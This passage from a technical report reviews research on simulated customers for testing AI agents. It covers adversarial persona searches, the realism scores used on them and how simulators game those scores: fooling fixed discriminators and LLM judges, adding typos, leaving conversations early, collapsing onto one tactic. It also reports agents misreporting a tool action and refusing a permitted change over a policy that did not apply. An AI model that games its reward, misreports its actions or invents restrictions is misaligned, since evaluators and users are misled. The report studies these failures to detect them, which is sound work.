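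StressSim was the hardest customer in both τ-bench domains, apart from the tie at zero. On MultiWOZ, the hand-written customer who asks for unavailable services was much harder than StressSim. Sharma and colleagues point out that this customer was less faithful to the goal, with 80% and 84% of conversations valid at the first attempt for two of the agents. But with Gemini the figure was 98%, and pass^4 was still 0.160 with this customer and 0.620 with StressSim. The search either missed a tactic that people had already written down or had rules that excluded it. Adding hand-written customers to the starting candidates would be an easy way to find out which.

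One conversation is also weak evidence about a set of instructions. If an agent fails 20% of the time whatever the customer does, 20 conversations have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, and the search will favor the instructions that happened to be in use. In one printed example, the winning instructions tell a customer with a broken chair to hesitate once and ask the agent to repeat what it is about to submit. The agent then said it had exchanged the chair for the chosen replacement, but its tool call requested an identical chair. The agent was clearly at fault, but it isn't obvious that the hesitation contributed. The five new conversations per task keep instructions that won by luck from inflating the published results, but the search still wastes effort on them.

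The tactics it found also depended on the agent. Instructions optimized against GPT-5.4-nano lowered Gemini's pass^4 in retail from 0.320 to 0.184, while instructions optimized against Gemini itself lowered it to 0.100. GPT-5.6-Sol's pass^4 started at 0.296, and instructions optimized against either smaller model had little or no effect on it (0.264 and 0.304), but a new search lowered it to 0.112. A simulator optimized to be difficult for one version of an agent may therefore not be difficult for the next.

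### Whether β makes a difference

Sharma and colleagues also varied β on MultiWOZ with Kimi K2.6 as the agent. They describe a small trade-off in which a lower β gives the optimizer more freedom to find failures but makes fewer conversations valid.

| Customer | pass^4 | Valid at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.820 | 0.940 |
| StressSim, β = 2 | 0.340 | 0.900 |
| StressSim, β = 5 | 0.384 | 0.940 |
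| StressSim, β = 10 | 0.420 | 0.980 |

The scoring formula doesn't support that explanation. A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, whatever β is, and an invalid one scores −β at best. Once β is above 1, every invalid conversation ranks below every valid one. Raising β further lowers all the invalid scores by the same amount, so the invalid conversations stay in the same order. Given the same conversations, the search would keep the same instructions, choose the same parents and return the same winner at β = 2, 5 and 10.

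β would matter if each version played several conversations and the search averaged the scores. Suppose one version is always valid and the agent completes half of the sub-tasks, for an average of −0.5. With another, the agent never completes anything, but one conversation in five is invalid, so the average is −β/5. That is −0.4 at β = 2, which wins, and −1 at β = 5, which loses. StressSim's objective is written as an average of this kind, but its algorithm estimates the average from a single conversation.

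β could also affect the model that rewrites the instructions, but only if its value appears in the general description of the objective that the model receives, or if the program uses invalid parents when it has no valid ones. Sharma and colleagues don't report either condition. The model also sees the parent's score, and it might make more cautious changes after a score of −10 than after −2, but parents otherwise come from the valid versions, whose scores don't contain β.

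Chance is the more likely explanation. If we treat the two searches as independent, the standard error of the difference between 0.340 and 0.420 is almost 0.10, which is larger than the difference. Both searches used the same 50 tasks, which should reduce that error, but chance also affected which instructions each search found. The validity rates appear to come from one first attempt per task, so 0.900 and 0.980 mean 45 and 49 valid conversations out of 50. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. All three settings fall in the predicted order, but three random numbers would do so one time in six.

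A better test would repeat each search several times and include values of β below 1, where the ranking changes. At β = 0.5, an invalid conversation in which the agent completes nothing scores −0.5 and ranks above a valid one in which it completes three of four sub-tasks (−0.75). At the values tested, StressSim's penalty worked as a pass/fail gate, so the sweep provides little evidence about the tradeoff between realism and difficulty.

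### TIPER: one persona for a whole domain

Xie and colleagues' search method, TIPER, uses a constraint with a tolerance. It searches for a single persona that is difficult across a whole domain, including on tasks not used in the search, whereas StressSim finds a different customer for each task.

In each of 15 rounds, GPT-5.5 reads conversations with the current persona and rewrites the persona to exploit a weakness in the agent. One filter rejects personas that are unnatural, tied to a particular task or instructed to break the rules, and another rejects near-copies of earlier ones. The new persona must then make the agent fail more often on a small batch of tasks than the current persona did. If it does, the search runs it in two conversations on each of 20 or 30 more tasks. Two language models check the failures, and the search rejects the persona if more than 5% of them contain a serious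 error by the customer.

That tolerance is stricter than it sounds, because one serious error exceeds 5% and eliminates any persona with fewer than 20 failed conversations. Thirty tasks give 60 conversations, and in the telecom domain GPT-5.4 failed about 18% of conversations with the default customer, which would be roughly 11 out of 60. The check is also noisy, because a persona that makes a serious error in 10% of its failed conversations would still pass about a third of the time if only 10 conversations failed (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

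TIPER also keeps a non-dominated set, but it compares personas by their difficulty on each task, without considering realism. It keeps a persona if no other is at least as hard on every task and harder on at least one, which preserves personas that expose different weaknesses. With 30 tasks, very few personas dominate one another, so TIPER limits the set to the three with the lowest average success rate. It then selects the one that is hardest on average.

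On new tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate fell in all 12 settings, with drops ranging from 5.8 percentage points in banking to 33.7 in mathematics. However, the 95% intervals for the drops in banking, retail and airline extend below zero, so the agent may have done no worse with the new personas there. Retail and airline are the settings closest to the customer-service tasks in τ-bench. When Xie and colleagues repeated the search for seven agents in four domains, the success rate fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 points, though eight of the 28 intervals extended below zero.

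Annotators read 150 failures that the automated judges had accepted, 30 from each of five domains. They found 148 valid, one invalid and one uncertain, and identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143. The judges therefore let very few invalid conversations through. The annotators did not read failures that the judges had rejected, so their review doesn't measure how many acceptable customers the search lost.

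In this audit, a conversation is valid if the customer keeps the assigned goal and facts and doesn't block access to essential information. Some conversations are harder to judge by this definition, but one that meets it uses the laptop and watch orders from the beginning of this report. TIPER's customer revealed the three requests one at a time but stated all of them before the agent changed anything. The agent had changed both the address and the laptop on the same order for the default customer, but it refused to make both changes for TIPER's customer, citing a policy restriction that didn't apply.

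Another example is more doubtful. A user wanted a function that describes the wind, and had exact temperature and wind-speed cutoffs in mind. The agent asked which units to use, whether the user had specific cutoffs, and how long the phrases should be. TIPER's user replied that the units weren't specified and that a simple phrase would do. The agent chose its own cutoffs, and the function failed the tests. Xie and colleagues count this as the agent's failure because it could have asked about the cutoffs again. But an agent could reasonably conclude from that reply that the user had no preference, and a person with exact cutoffs in mind would probably have mentioned them when asked. Rulings like this affect how much difficulty a gate permits at least as much as its percentage does.

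### Why removing the gate made the personas easier

An optimizer with fewer restrictions should find harder customers, but in the telecom domain the opposite happened.

| Version of the search | Fall in success, GPT-5.4 | Fall in success, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIPER | 25.3 points | 13.0 points |
| Without the gate on failures | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Without the filter on persona text | 4.3 | 4.9 |

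Xie and colleagues suggest that the checks steer the search away from shortcuts that work only on particular tasks. For example, a persona that makes the agent fail by misstating one order number won't cause many failures on tasks involving other orders. There may also be a simpler reason, since their evaluation removes invalid conversations before calculating success rates. If the versions without checks were evaluated the same way, any failures they caused by breaking the rules would have been excluded.

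Both explanations support keeping the gate during the search, since a search without one uses its budget on failures that the developer will later discard. The exact numbers are less reliable because they come from one domain and the 95% interval for the full method's 25.3 points runs from 12.3 to 38.9. However, the three versions ranked in the same order for both agents.

The difficulty also depended heavily on which model played the persona. In the original telecom test, GPT-5.4 played both the customer and the agent, and the agent's score fell by 25.3 points. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 played the same customer, the score fell by only 4.3 and 4.9 points, each measured against that model's default customer. The persona may be difficult only in combination with GPT-5.4's tendencies, which people don't necessarily share.

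### How hard is hard enough

Default simulators are easier than people, so making them somewhat harder can also make them more realistic. Xie and colleagues found that TIPER's personas scored higher than the default customer on a five-part version of the User-Sim Index, even though TIPER's search didn't reward similarity to people. The personas scored 73.1 in the airline domain and 74.3 in retail, compared with 67.5 and 72.0 for the default customer. Human customers scored above 90, and a hand-written customer who sends fragments scored 79.6 in retail. Realism and difficulty begin to conflict once the simulated customer is about as difficult as a real one, so a developer needs to know where that point is.

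*MIMESIS* gives an estimate for τ-bench with GPT-5.5 as the agent.

| Who plays the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Real people | 63.6% |
| Three frontier models | 82.4–84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, not trained as a user | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, not trained as a user | 47.6% |

The models trained to simulate users all came within 10.3 points of the human figure. The small models without this training were harder than people by about as much as the frontier models were easier.

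The human figure may come from an earlier study. It is identical to the 63.6% that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and *MIMESIS* doesn't describe a new study with people on τ-bench. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, part of the gap between real people and frontier models may exist because GPT-5.5 is a better agent than GPT-5.2. Developers should measure the human rate again with the agent they are testing.

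An overall success rate can also match by accident. Suppose an agent working with people succeeds in 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A simulator that produces 65% on both has the right average but is off by 25 points on each. *MIMESIS* therefore also reports a calibration error, which uses the User-Sim Index's comparison of success rates within bands of difficulty. Its 9-billion-parameter simulator had an error of 0.069, compared with 0.188 when GPT-5.5 played the customer. Comparing one group of people with another gave 0.081.

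Invalid conversations can also produce a match. Suppose an agent succeeds with 84% of the customers simulated by a frontier model. Its success rate would fall to 63.6% if the simulated customers withheld the order number in about a quarter of conversations, but those conversations would measure nothing about the agent. The validity checks have to come first, and the success rate should include only conversations that pass them.

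A simulator meant to match real customers needs a different difficulty reward from one meant to find the worst plausible customer. When the goal is to match real customers, the reward should fall when the simulator is harder than people as well as when it is easier. If $f$ is the agent's failure rate with the simulator and $f_{\text{human}}$ is its failure rate with people, the developer could use $-|f-f_{\text{human}}|$ as the reward in each difficulty band. When the goal is to find the worst plausible customer, the reward should rise with the agent's failure rate, as long as the conversations remain valid. StressSim and TIPER have this second goal.

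It is less clear which kind of customer is better for training. *MIMESIS* reports an experiment that trained a small agent with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS-9B as the customer, then tested it with nine simulators not used in training. The agent's average score was 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.54 after training with MIMESIS-9B, and training with MIMESIS-9B led to higher scores with all nine simulators. This supports training on more realistic customers, but all the test customers were simulated, and the two training simulators differed in much more than difficulty.

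A developer could also change the simulated user as the agent improves. In *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent monitored another agent's training and revised the simulated user, the rewards and the training settings, with an integrity check on each change. On ColBench, a programming benchmark, this raised a small agent's success rate to 60.0%, from 20.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Only one test changed the user alone, by using a rule-based user that the coding agent can edit in half of the conversations. The success rate in that test was 21.3%, and the difference from 20.0% is well within the variation between evaluations. The results therefore show that revising the whole training setup can help, but they don't show that making the user more difficult helps.

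None of these four studies trains a simulator using both the agent's failures and a realism score learned from real conversations. StressSim and TIPER search for failures and rely on prompted judges to check validity. MIMESIS learned from human conversations and is rewarded for naturalness, but not for making the agent fail. *EAU* adapts the simulated user to the agent's weaknesses but doesn't train that user to be realistic. A developer who wants to train for both difficulty and realism has to combine methods that researchers have mostly tested separately.

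### A tuning procedure

The following order of work takes account of the problems above. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Decide whether the simulator should match real customers or search for the worst plausible ones. To match them, measure the current agent's success rate with people in each difficulty band. Two hundred conversations give an overall margin of error of about seven points, so there is no reason to tune the simulator more closely than that.

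2. Separate the rules about goals and facts from the judgment of style. Don't count failures in which the simulated customer misstated the task. The style check should be no stricter than people can satisfy. Run it on real conversations that were not used to build it, including difficult ones, and set the minimum so that about 95% of them pass.

3. Start from a simulator already trained to be realistic, and add a few hand-written difficult customers to the candidates. Reward a failure only if the conversation passes both checks, give nothing extra for passing the style check by a wide margin, and charge a penalty for conversations that don't pass.

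4. Use one or two conversations to screen each candidate, then retest the best few on at least 20 new ones. Checking for rare errors takes more. To be 95% confident that the customer is at fault in fewer than 5% of failures, a developer needs 59 failures in a row without a serious error. These can come from many tasks, as long as they all use the same candidate.

5. Vary the style minimum, and run at least three searches at each setting. For every search, record both the failure rate and the share of conversations that are valid. If searches at the same setting differ from one another as much as the settings do, choose the stricter one. A developer who prefers a penalty like β should first check that changing it alters the ranking of the candidates.

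6. Make the final choice on tasks that the search did not use, and repeat the test with a different model playing the customer. To match people, choose the simulator whose success rates are closest to theirs across the difficulty bands. To find weaknesses, choose the hardest one that still passes the checks, and keep the other non-dominated candidates if they expose different mistakes. If most of the difficulty disappears when another model plays the customer, read the conversations before using it.

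7. If the agent will train on these customers, mix in ordinary ones and watch its success rate. If the agent fails every attempt at a task, it may learn as little from them as a hardened simulator learns from an agent that never fails. Repeat the search whenever the agent has changed substantially, because the old customers may no longer be difficult for it.

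## How realism scores are gamed, and how to detect it

A simulator can raise its realism score without becoming more like a person, even when nobody rewards it for making the agent fail. Gul and colleagues showed this by training versions of UserLM-2.0 that differed only in their naturalness reward.

| Reward for naturalness | Passed for human | Passed the quality check | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
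| Discriminator, retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 89.8% | 46.2% |
| None | 42.0% | 94.0% | 20.7% |
| LLM judge choosing between a real and a simulated conversation | 24.5% | 96.6% | 7.0% |
| LLM judge scoring from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 98.0% | 10.5% |
| Discriminator, trained once | 11.3% | 95.8% | 7.8% |
| Starting point, before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 75.9% | 27.8% |
| Real people | 100% | 87.9% | 80.2% |

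Three of the four naturalness rewards made the simulator less convincing than using no naturalness reward. Yet the simulators trained with those three rewards conveyed 89% to 93% of their sub-goals, and they passed the quality check, which looks for copied instructions and repeated messages, more often than real people did. A developer who watched only those numbers would have thought training was going well.

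The simulator also earned the maximum reward from the fixed discriminator within 75 steps, by writing longer messages in fewer turns. The discriminator had been trained on real conversations and on those of the fine-tuned starting model, so it probably had few examples of a customer who puts everything into one or two very long messages. Its scores for such customers were little better than guesses, and some were high. When Gul and colleagues read the conversations, they found that the simulator had settled on a narrow range of word and turn counts that reliably got past the discriminator.

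The LLM judges had a similar weakness. By the end of training, simulators rewarded by a judge averaged up to 400 words per turn.

### The best version is also easier to identify

The retrained discriminator prevented the worst of this, but reinforcement learning still made UserLM-2.0 easier for a specialized detector to identify. Comparing each version's scores with those of real people shows how far it was from the target.

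| Measure of naturalness | Starting point | UserLM-2.0 | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, an outside detector of AI text | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| Discriminator trained on all the study's simulators | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| New discriminator trained on this simulator alone | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |

These are average scores out of 100. With an average of 9.4 from the specialized discriminator, at most 19% of UserLM-2.0's conversations can have scored 50 or more on it. Since 71.8% passed at least one of the three detectors, at least 53% of all its conversations passed only because one of the two less specialized detectors accepted them.

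The higher Pangram score also comes entirely from harder tasks. With one sub-goal, Pangram's average fell from 91 to 89, but with seven it rose from 20 to 45. The specialized discriminator's average fell at every level, from 45 to 23 with one sub-goal and from 10 to 5 with seven.

A simulator might do better with a general detector and worse with a specialized one for two reasons. It may have picked up a habit that no person has and that Pangram doesn't recognize, or it may imitate a few kinds of user very well and neglect the rest. An ideal discriminator would give 9% to a simulator that perfectly copied only one tenth of real users, which is about what UserLM-2.0 got. The published averages don't show which explanation applies, so a developer would have to read the conversations that the specialized discriminator was most certain about.

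Another of the team's experiments shows how misleading an outside detector can be. A version of the simulator trained without the rewards for coverage and for ending properly scored 78.8 with Pangram, close to the 85.1 for real people. It also had the highest pass rate of any simulator in the study, at 81.2%. But the specialized discriminator gave it an average of 2.7.

This simulator's Pangram score improved by accident, since Pangram was never part of the reward. Pangram's developers trained it to tell human writing from an AI assistant's, not to judge whether a simulated customer behaves like a real one. Because Pangram is less reliable on short texts, Gul and colleagues joined each user's messages, but they stopped after the message that took the total past 100 words. Anything strange later in the conversation couldn't affect the score. Optimizing text can evidently make it look human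 to a general detector without making it resemble the people it is supposed to imitate.

### Nineteen features and a score of 0.990

Developers can also add a second score to catch what the first one misses. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) tries this with Persona Policies, a method that leaves the simulator's weights unchanged and searches for a program that writes personas. For each task, the program writes several sets of instructions for how the customer should communicate. A language model repeatedly edits the program, and the search keeps versions whose customers score well. The score rewards realism and variety, not failures by the agent.

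To calculate the realism score, the researchers reduce each conversation to 19 numbers based on the customer's messages, such as words per message, the share of very short messages, and how often the customer is polite or pushes back. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the probability that the customer is human. The researchers trained this model once, on real users and the default simulator.

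Chopra and colleagues recognized that the search might produce strange customers that this classifier had never learned to reject, so they added a term for *behavioral coverage*. (This is different from coverage of the intent, because it measures how well a group of simulated customers covers the range of real behavior.) Let $F$ be the simulated conversations for one task and $R$ the real conversations in the domain, each represented by its 19 numbers. The error is

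$$E=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{h\in R}\min_{f\in F}\|h-f\|+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\min_{h\in R}\|f-h\|.$$

The first average is large if some real users have no simulated customer near them, and the second is large if some simulated customers are far from every real user. Behavioral coverage is $1-E/(2d)$, or zero if that is negative, where $d$ is the average distance between two real conversations. The reported score is the average of human-likeness and behavioral coverage.

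On tasks from WildChat, the results were as follows. The User-Sim Index here averages only the four scores for behavior.

| Measure | Default simulator | Evolved personas | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (random forest) | 0.073 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Behavioral coverage | 0.002 | 0.533 | 0.700 |
| Communication style | 33.6 | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Disclosing information | 62.9 | 56.4 | 92.9 |
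| Clarification | 36.7 | 35.2 | 86.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 15.9 | 44.2 | 65.5 |
| User-Sim Index | 37.3 | 49.7 | 81.4 |

The random forest scored the evolved customers as human as real people, but on the index they closed less than a third of the gap between the default simulator and people. Also on the index, their handling of disclosure and clarification was slightly less realistic than the default simulator's.

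Both measures use the same 19 features, so the forest could have detected the difference, but a classifier relies on whichever features separate its training examples most easily. In the forest that Chopra and colleagues trained for one of their retail settings, three measures of message length and its variation account for 66% of the total feature importance. The default simulator there averaged 54.6 words per message, compared with 9.2 for people, so a forest could separate the two groups almost perfectly without using how customers respond to a request for clarification. A search can then get most of the available reward by shortening the messages. The WildChat forest may weigh the features differently, but it is subject to the same tendency to rely on the easiest ones.

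Individual customers may still have been convincing despite the discrepancy, because the index compares averages. Its formula also heavily penalizes small differences in rare behavior. If people express frustration in 0.5% of messages and the simulator does so in 1.5%, the score for that feature is only 50. A simulator designed to produce more difficult customers than the logs contain would also lose points, however real each of them seemed.

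Matching averages can also hide differences. In retail, the evolved customers used polite words at a rate of 0.14 and people at 0.15, which would score about 97 on the index. However, the two groups' distributions of politeness overlapped by only 69%.

The gap was also smaller in retail, where the same simulator model scored 0.784 on human-likeness and 76.5 on the index, compared with 0.953 and 87.8 for people. The domain with the highest human-likeness score therefore had the lowest index. This is good evidence against treating 0.990 as a measure of overall realism, but it doesn't prove that the search exploited a flaw in the forest.

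### What the second score could not prevent

The behavioral coverage term reflected part of the problem on WildChat, where the evolved personas scored 0.533 and small groups of real users scored 0.700. But this term is averaged with a second one, so a nearly perfect score on either could offset a mediocre score on the other.

The term also ignores how often each kind of customer appears. Suppose 90% of real customers are calm and 10% are furious. A simulator that produces nine furious customers and one calm one gets the same behavioral coverage as a simulator that produces nine calm customers and one furious one, because in both cases every real customer has a simulated customer who behaves similarly. This makes the term useful for a hardened simulator, which needs to overproduce difficult customers without being penalized, but it also means the term can't make the simulator's averages match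 those of real customers.

The features also limit it. In a separate experiment, Chopra and colleagues replaced the 19 numbers with *sentence embeddings*, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These separated people from language models so sharply that no simulator's conversations overlapped with the human ones. This made the original coverage term useless as a guide, so the researchers kept the half that measures whether each real user has a simulated customer nearby and dropped the half that penalizes simulated customers for being unlike anyone real.

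After a new search with embeddings, the classifier gave the evolved customers an average human-likeness score of 0.70, close to the 0.78 from the original features. The researchers conclude that the method doesn't depend on one set of features. But the same result shows that a classifier can rate conversations as probably human even when they lie outside the range of human conversations. This classifier had learned to separate people from the default simulator, and the evolved customers fell on the human side of that boundary despite being outside the human range.

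### Typos and lowercase

A simulator can drop capital letters much more easily than it can learn when a real customer would lose patience. So if the judge scores typos and lowercase as more human, optimization tends to produce them.

One of the evolved persona programs includes instructions for certain customers to type entirely in lowercase, leave out punctuation and misspell common words. None of the 19 features measures spelling or capitals, so the score can't have rewarded these habits directly. They probably came from the prompt used to have a language model critique each batch of conversations, which lists a lack of typos and a lack of pushback among the faults to look for. Chopra and colleagues also ran the search from a program that described only polite, trusting customers, and concluded from its success that the search had discovered difficult behavior in the data. But that run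 used the same critique prompt, so some of the difficulty may have come from the prompt's author instead.

Signs of careless typing are less effective against a trained discriminator. Gul and colleagues told all their prompted assistants that users make typos, punctuate carelessly and are too lazy to type much. Between 2.1% and 10.2% of the resulting conversations passed for human.

To find out whether a scorer is relying on spelling, a developer can correct the typos and capitals in both real and simulated conversations and score them again. If the simulated scores fall much further than the real ones, surface errors were raising them. The reverse test takes even less work. The developer can use a script to lowercase conversations from the default simulator and add some misspellings, then check how many now pass.

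A simulator can also announce a behavior instead of showing it. For example, a customer who is supposed to be vague might state clearly, "I'd rather not be specific about this." The reward in *MIMESIS* subtracts points for responses like that.

### Ten personas with one tactic

When a simulator produces a customer that scores well, optimization does little to push it toward different ones. Each conversation may then be convincing by itself, and the repetition is noticeable only when someone compares many of them.

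Giving personas different biographies does not always prevent this. Chopra and colleagues print the ten personas that one evolved program wrote for a retail task, in which a customer called Yusuf Hernandez wants to exchange a fleece jacket and change his default address. The personas include a commuter on a crowded train, a retired teacher, a legal clerk and a distracted parent. The program assigned "information gating", or giving away as little as possible, to only five of them, but all ten are instructed to hold back something the agent asks for. This is because the program's prompt includes a question about how each customer will "frustrate the agent's desire for a quick resolution".

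The scores for these ten customers are also erratic. The commuter and a hurried executive have the same five traits, yet their conversations scored 0.835 and 0.04. Two customers with none of those traits scored 0.25 and 0.89. Because each customer had only one conversation, a search could easily select a persona that scored well by chance.

Common measures of variety can miss collapse. In DIAL, Zhu and colleagues measured the share of distinct two-word sequences within each session. That catches a customer who repeats a phrase, but a simulator that wrote the same varied session a thousand times could still get a perfect score. They also used MAUVE, which groups messages by meaning and compares how real and simulated messages are distributed across the groups. When they raised the number of fine-tuning sessions from 40,000 to 160,000, MAUVE improved from 0.919 to 0.944 while phrasing within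 sessions became less varied.

Their figures for MultiWOZ appear to pool all the messages, which makes collapse across conversations visible. Distinct two-word sequences made up 23% of all two-word sequences for people, 11% for a fine-tuned simulator and 21% after three rounds of DIAL. The researchers had to stop fine-tuning after one pass through the data because further training made the simulator repeat identical sentences.

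Collapse also harms the agent. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a study of automatically generated tasks for agents, trained an agent with the same simulator model at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much the simulator's messages vary at random. At the low temperature, the agent's reward rose faster and higher, but its competence at the tasks declined because it had adapted to that simulator's quirks. At the high temperature, its performance held up. The result shows the danger of a uniform customer more clearly than it shows how to fix the problem, because neither simulator was trained for realism and random variation in wording is only one kind of diversity.

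### Leaving before the evidence builds up

Short conversations give a discriminator less evidence. After DIAL's first round, the discriminator's labels had a correlation of 0.06 with the true labels after one user message, 0.41 after five and 0.58 after ten. Gul and colleagues found a similar pattern with task length. UserLM-2.0's conversations passed for human 95% of the time when there was one sub-goal to convey, and 53% of the time when there were seven.

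Leaving early can raise a hardened simulator's reward in two ways, because a short conversation is more likely to pass for human and the agent can't finish a task it hasn't heard about. Suppose a customer has seven requests, and the reward is 1 when the agent fails in a conversation that passes for human, and 0 otherwise. A customer who makes one request and leaves would cause a failure every time, so if that conversation passes 95% of the time, the average reward is 0.95. A customer who stays for all seven requests passes 53% of the time, and if the agent fails in half of the conversations that pass, the average reward is about 0.27.

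UserLM-2.0's rewards for coverage and proper endings discourage this. A hardened simulator needs the same protection, or a rule that a failure doesn't count if the customer left before stating the whole task. Some real customers leave early, so a developer may want to keep a few such conversations for testing. They should appear about as often as they do in the logs and have their own category in the results.

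Discriminator scores should come from conversations of similar length. If a newer simulator seems more human overall but not after the fifth message, its conversations may have become shorter.

### Difficulty that the score leaves out

The most convincing of the ten Yusufs was the retired teacher, whose conversation scored 0.975. His instructions tell him to say he wants a red jacket but "forget" that he also wants a half zipper, and to misspell his email address, writing "exmaple.com", to make data entry harder.

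Real people do both of these things. But if the teacher never mentions the zipper, even a perfect agent will order the wrong jacket, and the script will record a failure. Leaving the zipper out doesn't lower the realism score, because none of the 19 features measures whether the customer conveyed the task. Chopra and colleagues rely on a sentence in the simulator's prompt saying that its goal and private information do not change. They don't report how often the evolved customers left something out. The teacher might also have remembered the zipper later in the conversation.

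This happened in a search that did not reward the agent's failures. Rewarding them would directly push the optimizer to make simulated users difficult in ways the realism score doesn't measure.

A goal tracker can catch missing or altered facts. The developer can also replay the conversation with the zipper requirement supplied or the email address corrected, and see whether the agent still fails. If the agent now succeeds every time, the customer caused the original failure. A misspelled email is more debatable, since a good agent could ask for another way to find the account. Because the optimizer will find such errors, the developer should decide how to count them before training.

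### Defenses and their costs

Retraining the discriminator has the strongest evidence, given the gap between the retrained and fixed versions. Gul and colleagues mix older conversations into the retraining and didn't test it without them. DIAL improved without older conversations, although three rounds may be too few for old ways of fooling the discriminator to come back.

Retraining the discriminator uses up real conversations. UserLM-2.0's training used nearly all of the 10,000 task intents reserved for it, so by the end few of the paired human conversations were new to the discriminator. Retraining also causes instability. To limit this, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* updated its discriminator only once for every five updates of the music model during the first 200 steps.

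A held-out discriminator, one not used in training, can show whether the gains are real, but only if it differs enough from the discriminator used in training. Turing-RL uses a second language model for its final scores, which rules out some quirks of the first. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn to exploit systematic blind spots in its judge, and two language models with similar instructions could share some of them. Gul and colleagues used both a commercial detector and new discriminators trained on each simulator's output, and only this combination exposed the mixed result for UserLM-2.0.

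Training and testing a new discriminator takes a modest number of sessions. DIAL trained its discriminator on 1,600 sessions and tested it on 400, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. A developer who keeps choosing the simulator that does best against a held-out discriminator is optimizing against it, so the final test needs a discriminator that nobody has used before.

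How a developer combines detectors also matters. Suppose three detectors each accept 10% of bad conversations, and their mistakes are independent. If a conversation needs to pass only one, as in the UserLM-2.0 study, 27% of the bad ones get through. Requiring all three would admit only 0.1%, but it would reject many real people. If we treat the average scores for real people as rough pass rates, only about 69% of them would pass all three. The developer can choose a rule between these extremes by first testing the options on real conversations.

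**Terms for behavioral coverage.** There is less evidence for these terms. Chopra and colleagues report no search without the term, so it's unclear how much worse the personas would have been. The term also takes a fair amount of compute, since scoring one version of the program took 25 to 50 complete conversations. It is still worth having for a hardened simulator because it discourages collapse without requiring realistic frequencies. It would work better if it set a minimum for each of the two scores instead of averaging them, and if its features included coverage of the intent.

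**Stopping rules.** Gul and colleagues tested the simulator every 25 steps. Among the versions that met their 85% minimum for coverage, they kept the one whose message lengths and number of turns were closest to people's. They measured closeness with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with their average:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

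The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of real and simulated messages is zero when they match and at most 0.69 nats. If 60% of real messages are short and only 10% of simulated ones are, it is about 0.15 nats.

This check needs no model and would have given early warning of trouble. The divergence kept growing in the runs with LLM judges, with the fixed discriminator and with no naturalness reward, while in the UserLM-2.0 run it came back down after every spike. But stopping at the right moment couldn't make up for a bad reward. The team appears to have chosen the final version of the fixed-discriminator run by the same rule, and only 11.3% of its conversations passed. Low divergence doesn't prove realism either. The version trained without a coverage reward kept its lengths and turns close to people's throughout, and the specialized discriminator still identified nearly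 all of its conversations as simulated.

Stopping also makes sense when a simulator scores higher than real people. On chat, Turing-RL's replies scored higher than the real ones on a measure of how closely a reply engages with the conversation and fits the person's history. Real people are sometimes vague or change the subject, so a simulator that never does is unrealistic. The reward should therefore stop increasing once the simulator's score matches that of real conversations.

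The table below pairs symptoms of gaming with checks that can narrow down the cause. Several of the checks, including the spelling test and the replays, are proposals that weren't tried in the studies above.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The realism reward reaches its maximum early in training | The simulator has found a weakness in a fixed scorer | Train a new discriminator on the latest conversations, and compare message lengths and turns with the logs |
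| An outside detector's score rises while a new discriminator's falls | A habit no person has, or a narrow range of users | Read the conversations that the new discriminator is surest about |
| The simulator scores higher than real people | The scorer rewards an idea of human behavior that people don't match | Score real conversations, and pay nothing above their level |
| Human-likeness is near 1 but the User-Sim Index is low | The scorer relies on a few easy features | List the features that matter most, and compare the full distribution of each one |
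| Typos and lowercase are more common than in the logs | A judge or prompt treats them as proof of a human | Correct the spelling in real and simulated text, then score both again |
| Customers have different biographies but delay the agent in the same way | Collapse onto one tactic | Count tactics across conversations, and measure variety over all of them together |
| Conversations get shorter as failures increase | The customer leaves before stating the task | Measure coverage of the intent, and compare realism after the same number of messages |
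| Many failures follow a missing or incorrect fact | The difficulty lies outside what the scorer measures | Run a goal tracker, then restore the fact and replay the conversation |
| The agent's training reward rises quickly but its success doesn't carry over | The agent has adapted to one simulator's quirks | Test the agent with a different simulator model |

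## Testing the simulator against real people

Logs, classifiers and language-model judges can all miss the same problem, so a developer eventually has to test the simulator with people. There are four ways to do this, each usually more expensive than the last. People can read conversations and try to pick out the simulated user. They can talk to a deliberately bad agent, which shows how a simulated user should react to one. They can talk to the agent under test, which shows whether its failures in simulation also happen with real users. They can also try an agent that has trained on the simulator. None of the studies below rewarded a simulator for making the agent fail, so a simulator rewarded this way might do worse in any of these tests.

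### Picking out the real user

In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator only for realism, using conversations between customers and merchants on a mobile app. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,040 real sessions, then used reinforcement learning to reward simulated users whose interest in the merchant's offer rose and fell much as the real user's had.

The test used a sample of 500 sessions. Annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation by users with the same profile and tried to pick the real one. They were right over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, 61.8% when the model had only been fine-tuned, and 49.5% with TRACER. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for 500 judgments is about 4.4 points.

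This panel was well prepared. Its ten members each had about a year's experience annotating data for AI, and they had a written guide on what to look for, including a warning that a good simulator may add typos on purpose. Their success against the general-purpose models also shows that they could do the task.

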